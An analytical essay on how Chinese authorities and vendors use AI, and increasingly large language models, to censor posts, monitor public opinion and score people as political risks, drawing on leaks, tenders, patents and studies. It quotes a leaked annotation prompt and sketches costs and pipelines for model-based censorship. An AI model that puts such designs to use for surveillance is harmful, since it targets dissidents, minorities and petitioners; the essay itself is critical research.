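At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that discussion of "150 years old" rose sharply on Chinese platforms before the authorities suppressed it. One WeChat user reported that a joke about "immortality" he had sent to a colleague appeared on his computer but vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. Another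 user tried the same phrase and got the same result.

A classifier could not have predicted the day before that "immortality" would become a political word. The quickest and oldest remedy is to add the word to a list by hand. But a keyword rule also catches readers of Chinese fantasy novels, whose heroes often seek immortality, and the system misses the topic until somebody notices it and updates the list.

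People can also protest without using words. During the demonstrations against Covid restrictions in November 2022, people held up blank sheets of paper. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that this made the protests harder to suppress, because nobody had written anything forbidden. They argue more generally that models trained on past data lag behind people who adapt to them, for example by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. They also argue that real threats are so rare that no amount of computing power can prevent large numbers of false alarms. But that number depends on the error rate. If a system wrongly flagged one harmless person in 100,000, a scan of a million people would raise only about ten false alarms. Their argument about evasion is stronger, because a more accurate model of last month's language can still miss a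 new code word.

Repression may make this worse. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a conference paper by the political scientist Eddie Yang, argues that people who fear punishment censor themselves, so AI systems have less useful text to learn from. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem", and finds that AI becomes less accurate at censorship as repression grows, especially in political crises, and that more data doesn't easily fix the problem.

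One possible remedy is to train models on posts from freer countries. Yang and a co-author note in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that such data can be valuable to repressive governments. Law doubts that it helps much, because people on foreign platforms use fewer of the puns and code words common inside China. Law also advises Chinese critics abroad to write plainly, so that they don't teach the censors new code words.

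Search engines may reduce the data problem by letting a model look up what a new word means, as SeTox did for insults. But SeTox relied on Google, which China blocks. A Chinese search engine would presumably leave out many of the pages that explain a forbidden political joke, so censorship would make the joke harder for the censors' software to interpret. A vendor with access to foreign sites could avoid this problem.

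### Minority languages

Ryan and colleagues, who work with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, report that China's large commercial models, including DeepSeek's, perform poorly in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. They attribute this to the small market, which gives companies little reason to build expensive models for these languages. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongolians and 1.7 million Koreans, and not all of them speak or read their group's language, partly because the government has cut teaching in it. Millions of people still post in these languages, and software that works only in Chinese can't analyze their posts. Some platforms advertise for reviewers who know Tibetan or Uyghur.

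The Chinese state is funding minority-language tools that the market does not supply. In 2019 and 2020 a government translation bureau developed speech recognition and translation software for seven minority languages. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a national key laboratory at Minzu University of China in Beijing to work on automated analysis of minority languages and on "security governance". The laboratory develops language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, and one of its main research areas is using them to analyse public opinion.

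The laboratory explains its purpose on its website, warning that people "with ulterior motives" spread false information online to undermine ethnic unity, and that this can grow into major incidents. Its researchers collect and classify posts from minority regions, including pictures, emoticons and videos. They aim to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" to detect topics, follow trends, analyse sentiment, issue early warnings and support decisions. A second centre at the same university has received state money for related projects, including one to track topics across Tibetan and Chinese posts and another across Mongolian and Chinese posts.

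The laboratory's achievements are much less clear. It claims to have built large knowledge bases for more than ten minority languages, and it has formed a consortium with six regional universities to share data. The knowledge bases and shared data would be useful for a monitoring system, but they don't show that one works. Ryan and colleagues say that in some cases the government is already testing sentiment analysis in minority languages, but they report no results.

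The evidence that the commercial models are weak is also thin, since Ryan and colleagues give no test scores for them either. They also mention a DeepSeek government service platform in Khorgos, a border city in Xinjiang, that can answer questions in Uyghur and Kazakh. Answering routine questions about permits is easier than recognising a veiled complaint, so the platform may work well enough while monitoring does not.

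Local officials, at least, seem to have thought that Tibetan models needed work. In June 2025, Lhasa's Party committee and city government announced a project to develop them, which they said would "solve the technical difficulties faced by our city". That September, China Mobile's Tibet branch published a notice seeking a contractor to move a Tibetan model onto servers with Huawei chips. The notice shows that such a model existed, but not how well it processed Tibetan text.

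Yang's data problem is probably at its worst in these regions. Uyghurs and Tibetans have more reason than most Chinese citizens to avoid writing anything political, so models have few examples of dissent to train on. Systems that link minority-language posts to Chinese ones may also translate posts before classifying them, and translation errors then cause classification errors. In Xinjiang, where the authorities have arbitrarily detained Uyghurs and other Muslims, a mistranslated post could get its author detained. An official who doesn't read Uyghur would be unlikely to notice the mistake.

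## Do the reports tell officials the truth?

Software that never misread a post could still leave rulers badly informed, because it handles only one of the steps between a person having a grievance and a ruler hearing about it. People decide whether to write anything, and platforms delete some posts. A vendor collects what remains and reports to the office that pays it, which then decides what to tell its superiors.

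Suppose 1,000 people in a city have a serious complaint about the city government. If 400 of them post about it, and platforms leave 300 of the posts up long enough for a vendor to collect them, software that recognises 80 per cent of those will find 240. If the city's propaganda department passes on 22 per cent of the 240, the province learns of about 53. Perfect software would raise this to only 66, but the province would learn of all 240 if the department honestly passed on everything the old software found. The 22 per cent comes from a real prefecture, and the other numbers are invented.

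### What people hold back

In a survey described in *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), 90.4 per cent of 523 respondents admitted to censoring themselves on Chinese social media at least a little. Their reasons included avoiding deletion, a suspended account or a summons from the police. The figure doesn't measure how much they left unsaid, since someone who once softened a joke counts the same as someone who never mentions politics. Respondents were also more careful when reposting than when commenting. Monitoring systems often rank posts by how many people repost them, so they probably underestimate interest in the topics people are most afraid to be seen sharing.

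Platforms then remove some of what people do write. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* describes frontline reviewers who check about 10,000 items a day, and second-line reviewers who check about 50,000. In an eight-hour shift, a reviewer checking 10,000 items has less than three seconds for each. Reviewers must make many mistakes at that speed, so the surviving posts are a poor sample even of what people dared to write.

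The authorities also add posts of their own. Commenters in Zhanggong wrote thousands of cheerful posts, which a crawler would have collected along with everyone else's. A vendor that didn't know which accounts belonged to commenters would have counted those posts as evidence that the public was content.

### What vendors have reason to report

A vendor wants its client to renew the contract. It can exaggerate a danger to make its service seem necessary, or play down criticism to please the officials who read the reports. We don't know which is more common, because outsiders rarely see the reports.

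Contracts also limit whom a vendor can tell. ChinaFile found that some agreements require vendors to keep negative public opinion "strictly confidential". If a vendor with such a contract finds its client accused of theft, it can't tell the province without breaking it.

A company that knows which posts worry an official could also sell their removal, or threaten to spread them. Hou found that some technology firms sold deletion to local governments until the central government outlawed it in 2015. Some sellers already risked prosecution under an interpretation of the criminal law that China's highest court and highest prosecuting body issued in September 2013. Anyone who demanded money by threatening to post or delete information online could be charged with extortion, and paid deletion on a large enough scale became an illegal business.

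In the best-known extortion case from those years, staff of the *21st Century Business Herald*, a financial daily, and its website took money from companies in return for holding back damaging stories. In December 2015 a Shanghai court sentenced Shen Hao, the newspaper group's former president, to four years in prison. Media organisations that sell opinion monitoring have a similar opportunity, since they learn about a client's troubles and can also publish them. The case doesn't show how often anyone in the monitoring business has used that opportunity.

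### What one prefecture left out

The best evidence on what officials tell their superiors is *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018). It uses emails leaked in December 2014 from the propaganda department of a prefecture, the level of government between a province and a county. Pan and Chen call it J. Prefecture and say only that it is in south central China.

The archive contained 643 monitoring reports. Pan and Chen focused on those from January to November 2014, which listed 1,412 different complaints that had caused anger online. The department emailed some reports to the province, with subject lines asking provincial leaders to inspect them, and kept the others. Pan and Chen compared the complaints the department knew about with those it passed on, and found that it had passed on 590 of the 1,412.

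They read every complaint and marked those that accused officials of corruption, violence or other lawbreaking. They also classed six of the prefecture's 12 counties as connected to its leaders, meaning that at least two of the 14 members of the prefecture's top Party committee had worked or been born there.

| Subject of the complaint | Listed by the department | Sent to the province | Share sent |
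|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing in connected counties | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing in other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| Everything else | 1,011 | 434 | 43% |

(The article's text gives 31 per cent for the prefecture, but 17 out of 78 is 22 per cent.)

Complaints from X. county, for example, went up to the province. They accused a former Party secretary of illegally selling village land and a police chief of torturing suspects. The department did not send the province two similar complaints from Y. county. Residents there said that the health insurance bureau had made them pay more than 2,700 yuan each in advance fees that never reached their accounts, and that about ten city management officers had beaten people for fun outside a building where officials were holding a conference on social stability.

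The department might have had innocent reasons for its choices, so Pan and Chen controlled for how common the issue was, how many people it affected, how angry the post sounded, whether its author had seen the events in person, and whether the province was responsible for solving the problem. They also controlled for whether the complaint was about protests or petitions, which the province might have heard about anyway. After these adjustments, a complaint about the prefecture's own wrongdoing was still 21 percentage points less likely to be reported to the province than other complaints. The gap between connected counties and the rest was 11 points, but it was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, so the evidence that the department protected its leaders' friends is weaker than the evidence that it protected the leaders.

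The most positive complaints were also 51 percentage points more likely to reach the province than the most negative ones. Only 20 of the monitoring reports described the overall mood as negative, and all 20 softened the description with phrases such as "tending toward the negative".

The department's superiors judged about half of its performance on monitoring and reporting, using criteria such as the number of complaints it collected. The department could meet these criteria without lying, by sending hundreds of genuine complaints and leaving out the dangerous ones. Pan and Chen think superiors are less likely to punish an omission than a false statistic. The head of the department also depended on the prefecture's leaders for promotion, not on the provincial propaganda department.

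The province could have found most of the missing complaints. On websites that it ran, the prefecture was more likely to delete accusations against itself. But 84 per cent of the complaints were on sites it did not control, and most remained public. The department left complaints out of its reports anyway, which suggests that it didn't expect its superiors to search for them. By December 2016, Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign had not touched any of the prefecture-level officials, including those whom residents had accused. The prefecture's Party secretary won a seat on the province's top Party committee that year.

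The study covers one prefecture and one channel. Officials may have passed on some of the missing complaints by telephone or in person. Nobody checked whether the accusations were true, and Pan and Chen could not be certain that the emails were genuine, though the size and complexity of the archive make a forgery very unlikely. The emails contain only what the department chose to write down, so staff may have ignored other complaints.

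To judge how typical J. Prefecture was, Pan and Chen looked at the careers of leaders in 54 randomly chosen prefectures. They assumed that officials who still had a higher Party post to aim for had more to hide than superiors who had already reached theirs. In 45 of the 54, the leaders were in the same position as those in J. Prefecture. They estimate that between 20 and 83 per cent of China's prefectures had similar incentives. Even the low end would mean dozens of prefectures.

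The department's own staff compiled these reports, and the emails don't show what a vendor told them. Better monitoring software would have given the same staff more complaints to choose from and helped them find accusations against their leaders sooner.

### Why a central government may tolerate criticism

Leaders in Beijing and prefecture leaders have different interests. Complaints about a corrupt county chief threaten the chief, but they contain information the central government wants. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen has argued that this gives an authoritarian government a reason to allow some criticism. Zhang and colleagues apply his argument to internet control and suggest that higher-level cyberspace offices may tolerate criticism of local governments to get information.

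*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) presents censorship as a trade-off. Censorship makes it harder for people to organise against the government, but a large state also needs some information from people who don't work for it. In this account, China lets the internet keep the central government informed while preventing people from using it to organise.

This fits the experiments in which King, Pan and Roberts found that censors removed posts about protests and left most criticism alone. Another possible explanation is that overworked censors ignored grumbling because it seemed harmless. Local offices don't always respect the arrangement. Many of the posts that District T got platforms to remove were the kind of local complaint a higher office could learn from.

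Higher offices are partly responsible for this. Zhang and colleagues report that District T's superiors expected hourly reports and daily summaries of unwanted posts. Staff responded by trying to resolve problems before their superiors heard about them. Sometimes that meant solving the problem, but it could also mean getting rid of the post.

### Does censorship weaken the software?

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that machine learning could help dictatorships overcome their old weakness, which was that no central office could make sense of all the information it gathered. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in Foreign Affairs, that officials whose careers depend on data will distort it, and that machine learning can't fix this. They also expected biased systems to do more damage in authoritarian countries, where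 fewer people can openly point out the errors. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) describes the essay's claims as plausible arguments that the three of them had not tested.

Eddie Yang, who earlier called the authoritarian data problem the "digital dictator's dilemma", did test part of the argument. According to Farrell, Yang took 10 million Weibo posts and scored them with a political sensitivity model from a real Chinese social media company. Training on more of the same censored data barely improved accuracy. Adding Twitter posts by Chinese speakers on similar subjects improved it significantly, because they contained political language that people avoided on Weibo. This is compatible with Law's doubts about foreign data if the Twitter posts helped but did not close the gap.

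Censorship also affects software with no political purpose. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. One set was trained on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, and the other on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia. The two sets linked very different adjectives to words such as "democracy", "freedom" and "collective action". Engineers use embeddings as a starting point for classifiers, so a sentiment classifier could give a post a worse score for mentioning democracy, whatever its author thinks. The censored text is also much easier to get in bulk. According to Yang's *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), Baidu Baike has more than 27 million entries, while the Chinese Wikipedia has 1.3 million.

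Cao, Li and Yue (2025) give the argument some indirect support in *AI-tocracy*. They tested an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. Missing data could explain the difference, but so could the company's settings or inconsistency among the human censors. Cao and colleagues think the system's main strength is profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. Self-censorship probably hampers profiling less than it hampers reading opinions, because a profile can also draw on whom a person follows and when they are online.

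The data problem is easiest to overcome when the aim is censorship. A model trained on text from around the world, which includes plenty of dissent, can recognise dissent in a post even if few people in China write it. The problem is much harder to overcome when officials want to know what the public thinks. If a million people have stopped trusting a leader and none of them writes about it, a model can learn from other people's Twitter posts how such distrust is expressed, but not how many people feel it.

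The problem also depends on the subject. Residents of J. Prefecture made well over a thousand complaints in eleven months, many accusing officials by name, so the province had plenty of data on local corruption but lacked honest reports. Criticizing the top leadership is most dangerous, so on that subject the shortage probably begins with people keeping quiet.

### Can the centre go round its officials?

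If local officials hide bad news, the central government can try to read the posts itself. Margaret Roberts, who worked with Yang and with King, told Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that automation might let governments depend less on human agents whose interests differ from their own. A central office with good software would not need J. Prefecture's propaganda department to summarise what residents there say.

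There is evidence that this can work. Pan and Chen cite a study by Qin, Strömberg and Wu, who found that Weibo posts mentioning officials' names together with corruption predicted which officials the authorities would later charge. The same economists estimated that one person would need 2,080 hours, or about a year of work, to find three years of strikes in the related Weibo posts by hand. A province could easily have afforded that, so cost alone probably doesn't explain why J. Prefecture's superiors weren't looking. Better software will not help if provincial leaders don't want to know about a scandal in a prefecture, perhaps because they appointed its officials and would be embarrassed too.

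The central government seemed keener. When Pan and Chen wrote, it was building a national system to collect information from social media and intended to finish it by 2020. But the plan stopped at prefectures, leaving out the counties and townships where officials deal with the public most often. Jennifer Pan told Truex that she did not know whether AI would make information easier to sort, because the same technology lets people produce far more of it.

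Beijing could also ask the platforms for posts they have deleted or held back, if the platforms keep copies. This would restore much of what District T's mass reporting removes from the record, but it wouldn't show what people had decided not to write.

Complaint hotlines, petition offices and government apps give citizens another way to reach higher officials, one that doesn't depend on what people are willing to say in public. But a local petition office, like a local propaganda department, answers mainly to the local government, so it too can fail to pass complaints on. An app or hotline that reports directly to Beijing avoids this. Farrell notes that leaders also commission opinion polls that only officials may read, but people who fear the government may not answer honestly.

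Local officials do respond to the possibility of complaints to their superiors. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu sent requests for help to 2,103 Chinese county governments through their websites. About a third replied to an ordinary request. Counties were considerably more likely to reply when the writer threatened to complain to a higher level of government or hinted at collective action.

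County officials who fear exposure can solve the problem, as the central government would want, or pressure the person who complained. District T's staff did both, and each time the problem disappeared from the record. If Beijing read every public post directly, local officials would find it much harder to hide complaints from it, and they would have more reason to stop people from posting them.

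## What have large language models changed?

Monitoring vendors could sort posts by topic and attitude years before large language models (LLMs) existed. LLMs mostly change how much labour sorting and reporting take. A leak reported in March 2025 shows how somebody in China planned to use one for this work.

### The leaked dataset

Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found data on an unsecured server in China. The news site Global Voices puts the total at 300 gigabytes and 133,000 items. Researchers at China Media Project examined a small part of the data and found official announcements and opinion pieces, each with the same instruction for a language model.

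The instruction tells the model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management". The model must read the whole article and assign it to one of 38 categories, in order to "filter the information for use in public opinion monitoring services". It answers in JSON, a text format that programs can easily read, so software could file thousof articles without anybody looking at them. When the researchers gave the instruction and an article to Ernie Bot, the search company Baidu's chatbot, it returned one of the listed categories.

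Most of the 38 categories the researchers describe are ordinary, such as culture and sports. Three are labeled "highest priority": military information, social developments, and current political affairs. Social developments covers social problems, conflicts over people's livelihoods, and emergencies. Articles in this category included one about a doctor imprisoned for fraudulent diagnoses, and advice for families whose relatives Shanghai police had detained without charge. Under political affairs, the instruction mentions Taiwan's political situation, the only specific example in any category.

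The model sorts articles only by subject. It labels both a bulletin about goodwill between Chinese and Indian border troops and a since-deleted article that called the region around North Korea a "powder keg" as military information. The label can help an office choose which articles to read, but a censor would need to know more before deleting anything. The categories also overlap, with reports about officials sentenced for corruption appearing under both social developments and political affairs.

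Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at Berkeley, expects a model trained on such instructions to greatly improve the "efficiency and granularity" of information control, according to Global Voices. A gain in efficiency is plausible, but a gain in granularity is less obvious, because 38 broad subjects are no finer than the topics buyers already asked for. In 2017, for example, Fuzhou's propaganda department wanted to follow subjects as narrow as city rankings. The model's main advantage is flexibility. To start following strikes, an operator could add one line to the instruction, while an older system would have needed a new keyword list or a newly trained classifier.

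Outsiders don't know who built the dataset or whether anyone used it. The server had a link to Baidu, but China Media Project could not confirm that the company was the source. Baidu also sells cloud services, so the data may have belonged to a customer. The articles date from roughly February to December 2024, which means somebody was collecting them until shortly before the leak. That is consistent with either a working service or a test.

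The files may also have been training material. Engineers often have a large model label many texts and then use the labels to train a smaller, cheaper classifier. The state broadcaster CCTV reported in 2025 that machines did about 60 per cent of data labelling in China. The origin of the three priorities is unclear. The researchers found no official regulation that uses these categories, so a company may have guessed what its clients would care about.

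Even the size of the dataset is puzzling. If 133,000 items fill 300 gigabytes, they average more than two megabytes each, enough for about 750,000 Chinese characters of plain text. News articles are not that long, so either the server held much more than articles or the count covers only part of the data.

### What vendors sell and offices buy

The vendor Eefung claims a more than tenfold gain in efficiency from its Eagle Eye Early Report System. Ryan and colleagues say the system helps analysts write reports by combining "intelligent big-data analysis with expert judgement". They don't mention a language model in their description, though drafting reports is an obvious use for one.

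Even if the claim is true, an analyst's whole job would speed up much less. Suppose an analyst spends three hours of an eight-hour shift writing reports and five hours reading and checking posts. If writing becomes ten times as fast, it takes 18 minutes and the same work takes 5.3 hours, so the analyst can do about one and a half times as much as before. Automatic reports also aren't new. In 2022 the staff of District T already had a program that produced daily and weekly reports in official style.

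Baidu has built its Ernie models into the content review tools it sells to other companies. Clients can install the tools on their own servers, which suits state-linked customers that have to keep data in China.

Some government tenders from 2026 mention large models. One, for Shanghai's 12345 hotline, which takes residents' complaints and questions, covers a year of data analysis and "large model technical support". It requires models that find hot topics, analyse difficult events and warn of risks. A large model is also meant to recognise what callers want, draft work orders and suggest solutions to staff. The stated aim is to move from handling complaints promptly to dealing with problems before anybody complains. An office could mend a road before people phone about it, but it could also use the same warnings to identify groups of angry residents and visit them early.

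In a smaller change, Shanghai's Changning district sought a shared platform where its offices could run several models. The tender names DeepSeek and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen models. An office with access to such a platform can have a model sort posts or draft a report without buying a monitoring product.

Other buyers still want vendors to provide staff. Shanghai Open University's August 2026 contract doesn't mention language models and requires the vendor to show attendance records for its ten or more on-site staff at the final inspection. A vendor that did the work with a model and two employees would fail the inspection even if its results were better.

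Few tenders name LLMs, but this doesn't prove that few offices use them, because an office can use a model through someone else's system. China's internet regulator encourages this in its national guidance for government use of AI. According to CSET's translation, *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence*, the regulator wants offices to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and prediction, but it tells lower levels of government to use the same systems as their superiors instead of adopting their own.

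Shared systems would cut some of the waste in cities like Beijing, which has about 40 separate systems, and let higher offices see more of what lower offices are doing. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND Corporation report, Jake Rinaldi and Mei (2026) conclude that AI in Chinese internal security is "a workaround, not a restructuring". Xi Jinping has centralised authority over security work without unifying the bureaucracy that carries it out, and they think using AI to remove old vulnerabilities may create new ones. If they are right, a model that summarises reports from many offices will still depend on what each office chose to enter.

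Patents give an idea of what companies and universities hope to build. In a February 2026 review, China Media Project found many that feed data from cameras, sensors, social media and neighbourhood workers' reports into AI models. A private company in Shenzhen proposed using Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, to search social media for "negative sentiment" as a sign of urban safety risks. The patent's main examples are natural disasters and damaged infrastructure, but the same design would work for protests. Other patents refer to DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie, and Spark, from the speech recognition company iFlytek.

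Chinese models have an advantage over American ones for this work, because agencies don't want to send sensitive data abroad. The researchers leave open whether anyone will fully deploy the systems described in the patents.

### Is a model cheaper than a reviewer?

Ryan and colleagues found that the most common pay for content reviewers in China is 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. We can compare this with the cost of a model, but the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Models read and write text in tokens, which in Chinese are often one or two characters long, and companies usually charge by the token. Suppose that:

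- a vendor has 200,000 posts a day to read, as in the earlier example of what keyword rules might let through;
- each post uses 1,000 tokens, of which 800 are the instruction and list of categories, 150 are the post and 50 are the answer;
- a million tokens cost 1 yuan (about 14 cents) on a small open-weight model, which is one that anyone can download and run;
- a reviewer works five days a week and checks 10,000 posts a day, like the frontline reviewers on Chinese platforms.

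The model would process 200 million tokens a day for 200 yuan, or 6,000 yuan in a 30-day month. Without it, the vendor would need 20 reviewers on duty every day. Allowing for days off, it would have to employ 28 people, who would cost between 84,000 and 168,000 yuan a month. If reviewers took 30 seconds for each post, the vendor would need about 290 employees.

| Way of handling 200,000 posts a day | Cost per month |
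|---|---|
| Reviewers, 30 seconds per post | 875,000 to 1.75 million yuan |
| Reviewers, 10,000 posts a day each | 84,000 to 168,000 yuan |
| Language model reads every post | 6,000 yuan |
| Older classifier first, language model rereads its 2,036 alerts | about 60 yuan for the model |

The token price is an assumption, but it could be quite wrong without changing the result. The model stays cheaper than the fast reviewers until the price reaches somewhere between 14 and 28 yuan per million tokens. The table leaves out the cost of engineers, servers for the older classifier and the employer's share of social insurance. A vendor that hired an engineer at 30,000 yuan a month to look after the model would still save money.

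In practice, though, vendors already had classifiers and people read only the alerts, so no vendor was paying 28 people to read every post. In the earlier example, a classifier with a false positive rate of 1 per cent left analysts with 17 hours of checking a day. If a language model reread the 2,036 alerts and removed nine-tenths of the false ones, the checking would take about two hours. The vendor would save the work of two or three reviewers, worth 8,000 to 16,000 yuan a month. This is a good return on 60 yuan, but small next to the price of many contracts.

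Many clients wouldn't get even this saving. An office that wants analysts on duty at all hours, as the Beijing traffic police did, has to staff the same shifts no matter how little the analysts have to check.

Language models may matter more for the posts that keyword rules now discard, which in the earlier example included a fifth of the important posts. A vendor could instead have a model read all 150 million items that Beijing's station committee wanted processed each day. On the same assumptions, this would cost 150,000 yuan a day, or about 55 million yuan a year. The People's Daily monitoring unit could bring in up to 200 million yuan a year in 2014, so only the largest vendors could afford this, and they would have to spread the cost over many clients.

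False alarms would also multiply, as they would with an older classifier. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, checking them would take people 1,250 hours a day, so the vendor would need a stronger model to reread the flagged posts, or a way to raise the threshold without losing the posts it wanted.

Law cites a Taiwanese government institute's estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan (about $199 billion) on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget, and notes that nobody knows whether AI has reduced this spending. Reviewers' pay is a tiny part of that sum, and if AI makes reading cheaper, offices may read more instead of spending less.

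### Why do companies still hire reviewers?

Companies were still hiring people to read posts in 2025, even though models are so cheap. Ryan and colleagues studied more than 100 job advertisements from that year to see what employers wanted from content reviewers. The jobs usually require a bachelor's degree, basic computer skills and the ability to follow detailed guidelines. But employers also ask for "political acumen" and a "strong sense of news sensitivity", and some want reviewers who can spot topics that are about to become popular.

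Many of the advertised jobs also involve improving the software. Reviewers report posts that the system wrongly removed or missed, and point out new slang and coded references. Engineers can then use these corrections to train the next version. Managers, who typically earn 10,000 to 20,000 yuan a month, organise this exchange. Baidu sells a product that divides the work in the same way, with software checking posts first and people handling satire, coded speech and posts that depend on context.

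The advertisements are good evidence that companies still wanted reviewers in 2025, but weaker evidence for Ryan and colleagues' explanation that software lacks political judgement. An employer may ask for political acumen because the phrase is standard in such advertisements, or because it wants someone to blame when a forbidden post gets through. The study also has no comparable sample from earlier years, so it can't show whether companies were hiring fewer reviewers than before. Most of the employers are not monitoring vendors, though the tenders for analysts suggest that vendors need people too.

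Models released in 2026 are much stronger than those employers had when they wrote the advertisements. They weaken the argument from language more than the others, since the models of 2025 were already much better than their predecessors at catching harmful new words. Models still struggled with irony in the tests from spring 2026, but we should expect the gap between models and people to shrink.

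How well models handle shifting political instructions is harder to judge. A model can probably apply a written directive, like those Hangzhou's officials sent after Li Wenliang's death, as well as a new graduate can, and it can start within seconds. Before a directive arrives, a reviewer has to guess what the authorities will soon object to. Experienced reviewers may be better at this than a model, but nobody appears to have published a comparison.

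China's own rules on training data also create an obstacle for its developers. A national standard requires providers of generative AI services to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal or undesirable". This makes a chatbot less likely to repeat forbidden opinions, but leaves the model with fewer examples of the content censors want it to recognise. A vendor can get around this by further training an open-weight model on its own examples, and the standard may not cover the vendor's internal tools.

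Even with better models, companies and offices will probably want a person to approve important decisions and take responsibility for them for some time, because legal liability and officials' careers are at stake. But one person can approve the work of a much larger system, so fewer people will likely read ordinary posts, and a smaller group will handle doubtful cases and write the instructions.

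Recent government contracts don't yet show such a fall. The station committee in Beijing asked for a bigger team in 2026 than in 2025, though the addition of two airports may explain the increase. Repeating the study with advertisements from late 2026 would be a better test.

### From judging posts to scoring people

So far the models have judged texts. Police and their suppliers also want to know which people are dangerous, and they began scoring people before they had LLMs. Papers, Please (2025), a website about identity checks, quotes an Associated Press investigation that describes how officials in Xinjiang rated residents as high, medium or low risk. They often used a 100-point scale and took points off for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or being Uyghur.

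A police handbook published in 2018 describes a more elaborate system, an application from Hunan province. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) reproduces the handbook's screenshots of it. Officers could look up a person's train journeys, hotel stays, calls and bank records, and the program warned them when a "high risk" individual arrived in their area. It also counted the local "ethnic minorities" alongside former convicts and drug users. Many officers had never learned to enter the data properly, which was one weakness of the system.

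Platforms also score their users. Ryan and colleagues describe a Tencent system that gives accounts behavioural risk scores and penalises repeated violations more heavily.

LLMs make it possible to use messy text, such as comments, case notes and transcripts of phone calls, without someone first organising it into a table. In August 2025, Guizhou Normal University filed a patent for a system that uses OpenAI's GPT models as a "core reasoning tool" to predict "social governance incidents". According to China Media Project, the system would take into account a person's personality traits, long-term emotional states and exposure to "negative cultural influences". The patent doesn't specify how anyone would collect data on these influences.

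The Southwestern University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing designed a system to monitor petitioners, people who ask higher authorities to correct a wrong by an official or a neighbour. Cameras and microphones in government offices would look for signs of strong emotion. The system would also rate people as high risk if they had been out of steady work for more than a year, were homeless, had not left home for seven days or more, or had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month. Some petitioners have lost their jobs or homes because of the wrong they are petitioning about, so the system would treat that harm as a reason to watch them.

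Only the rule about inflammatory comments needs a language model, and the model's errors on single posts add up when the system uses them to judge people. Suppose a petitioner writes 100 harmless comments a month and the model wrongly calls 2 per cent of them inflammatory. If the errors are independent, the chance that it flags four or more of the 100 is about 14 per cent. Over a year, the chance that this happens in at least one month is about 84 per cent. A 2 per cent error rate would be good for classifying posts, but at that rate the system would eventually label most petitioners who comment this often as high risk. In practice the errors aren't independent, because the model would probably misread the same sarcastic people repeatedly and others rarely.

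Companies also sell similar ideas directly to the police. In *China's security state sells an AI dream* (2025), the New York Times reporter Vivian Wang describes a conference in Beijing where executives pitched their products to officers from across the country. One chief executive suggested that his software could help police understand a person's habits, connections and state of mind from medical history, online shopping, dealings with neighbours and use of smart appliances. A representative of iFlytek said its software could infer when callers were talking about a crime indirectly. He also called police reports a valuable source of data for the company, which suggests that firms gain data as well as money from police contracts.

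Wang couldn't tell how many of the products worked, but procurement documents show that some offices were buying. SDIC Intelligence, a state-owned company at the conference, had won a $2 million contract to help the southern city of Dongguan build profiles of mobile phone users from their movements, deliveries and contact lists. A county government in the south-west bought a $200,000 platform from the same firm to analyse where people go and when. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, names AI as a main reason criminal cases fell 12.8 per cent in 2025, but a fall in recorded cases alone can't show what caused it.

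The most detailed evidence on LLMs and political risk comes from a large set of internal files leaked in September 2025 from Geedge Networks, a company that sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering internet traffic. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes minutes and progress reports in which Geedge's researchers explored how language models could combine intercepted data, including location histories, social ties and browsing. The researchers wanted to profile "harmful" individuals and predict what they would do next, and with whom.

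There is no sign in the files that Geedge succeeded. In documents from 2024, the most recent year in the leak, the researchers discuss "GPU limitations", meaning a shortage of the chips that run large models. They then turned to knowledge graphs, an older method that stores facts as links between people, places and things, and looked for ways to get more out of the Nvidia A800 chips they already had. Benson and Goldstein attribute the change to American export controls, which cut off the supply of such chips in October 2023, and they argue for keeping the controls strict. The timing and the researchers' own complaints support their explanation. But a knowledge graph is also a sensible way to record who contacts whom, so Geedge might have used one anyway.

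Later accounts of the files differ in emphasis. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) says that Geedge is developing tools that estimate a person's "political risk" before the person takes any public action. Barnes's New York Times article *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (2026) describes a company that struggled to develop the technology while the American restrictions were in place. Benson and Goldstein themselves write that it remains unclear what such systems can currently do.

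Chips are a more serious limit here than for sorting posts, because people generate much more data than they post. If a model read 20,000 tokens of records about each resident of a city of a million people every day, it would process 20 billion tokens a day, 100 times as many as in the example with 200,000 posts. At 1 yuan per million tokens, this would cost about 7.3 million yuan a year, or roughly $1 million. A city that can pay $2 million for phone profiles can afford this, if a provider has enough chips to offer that price.

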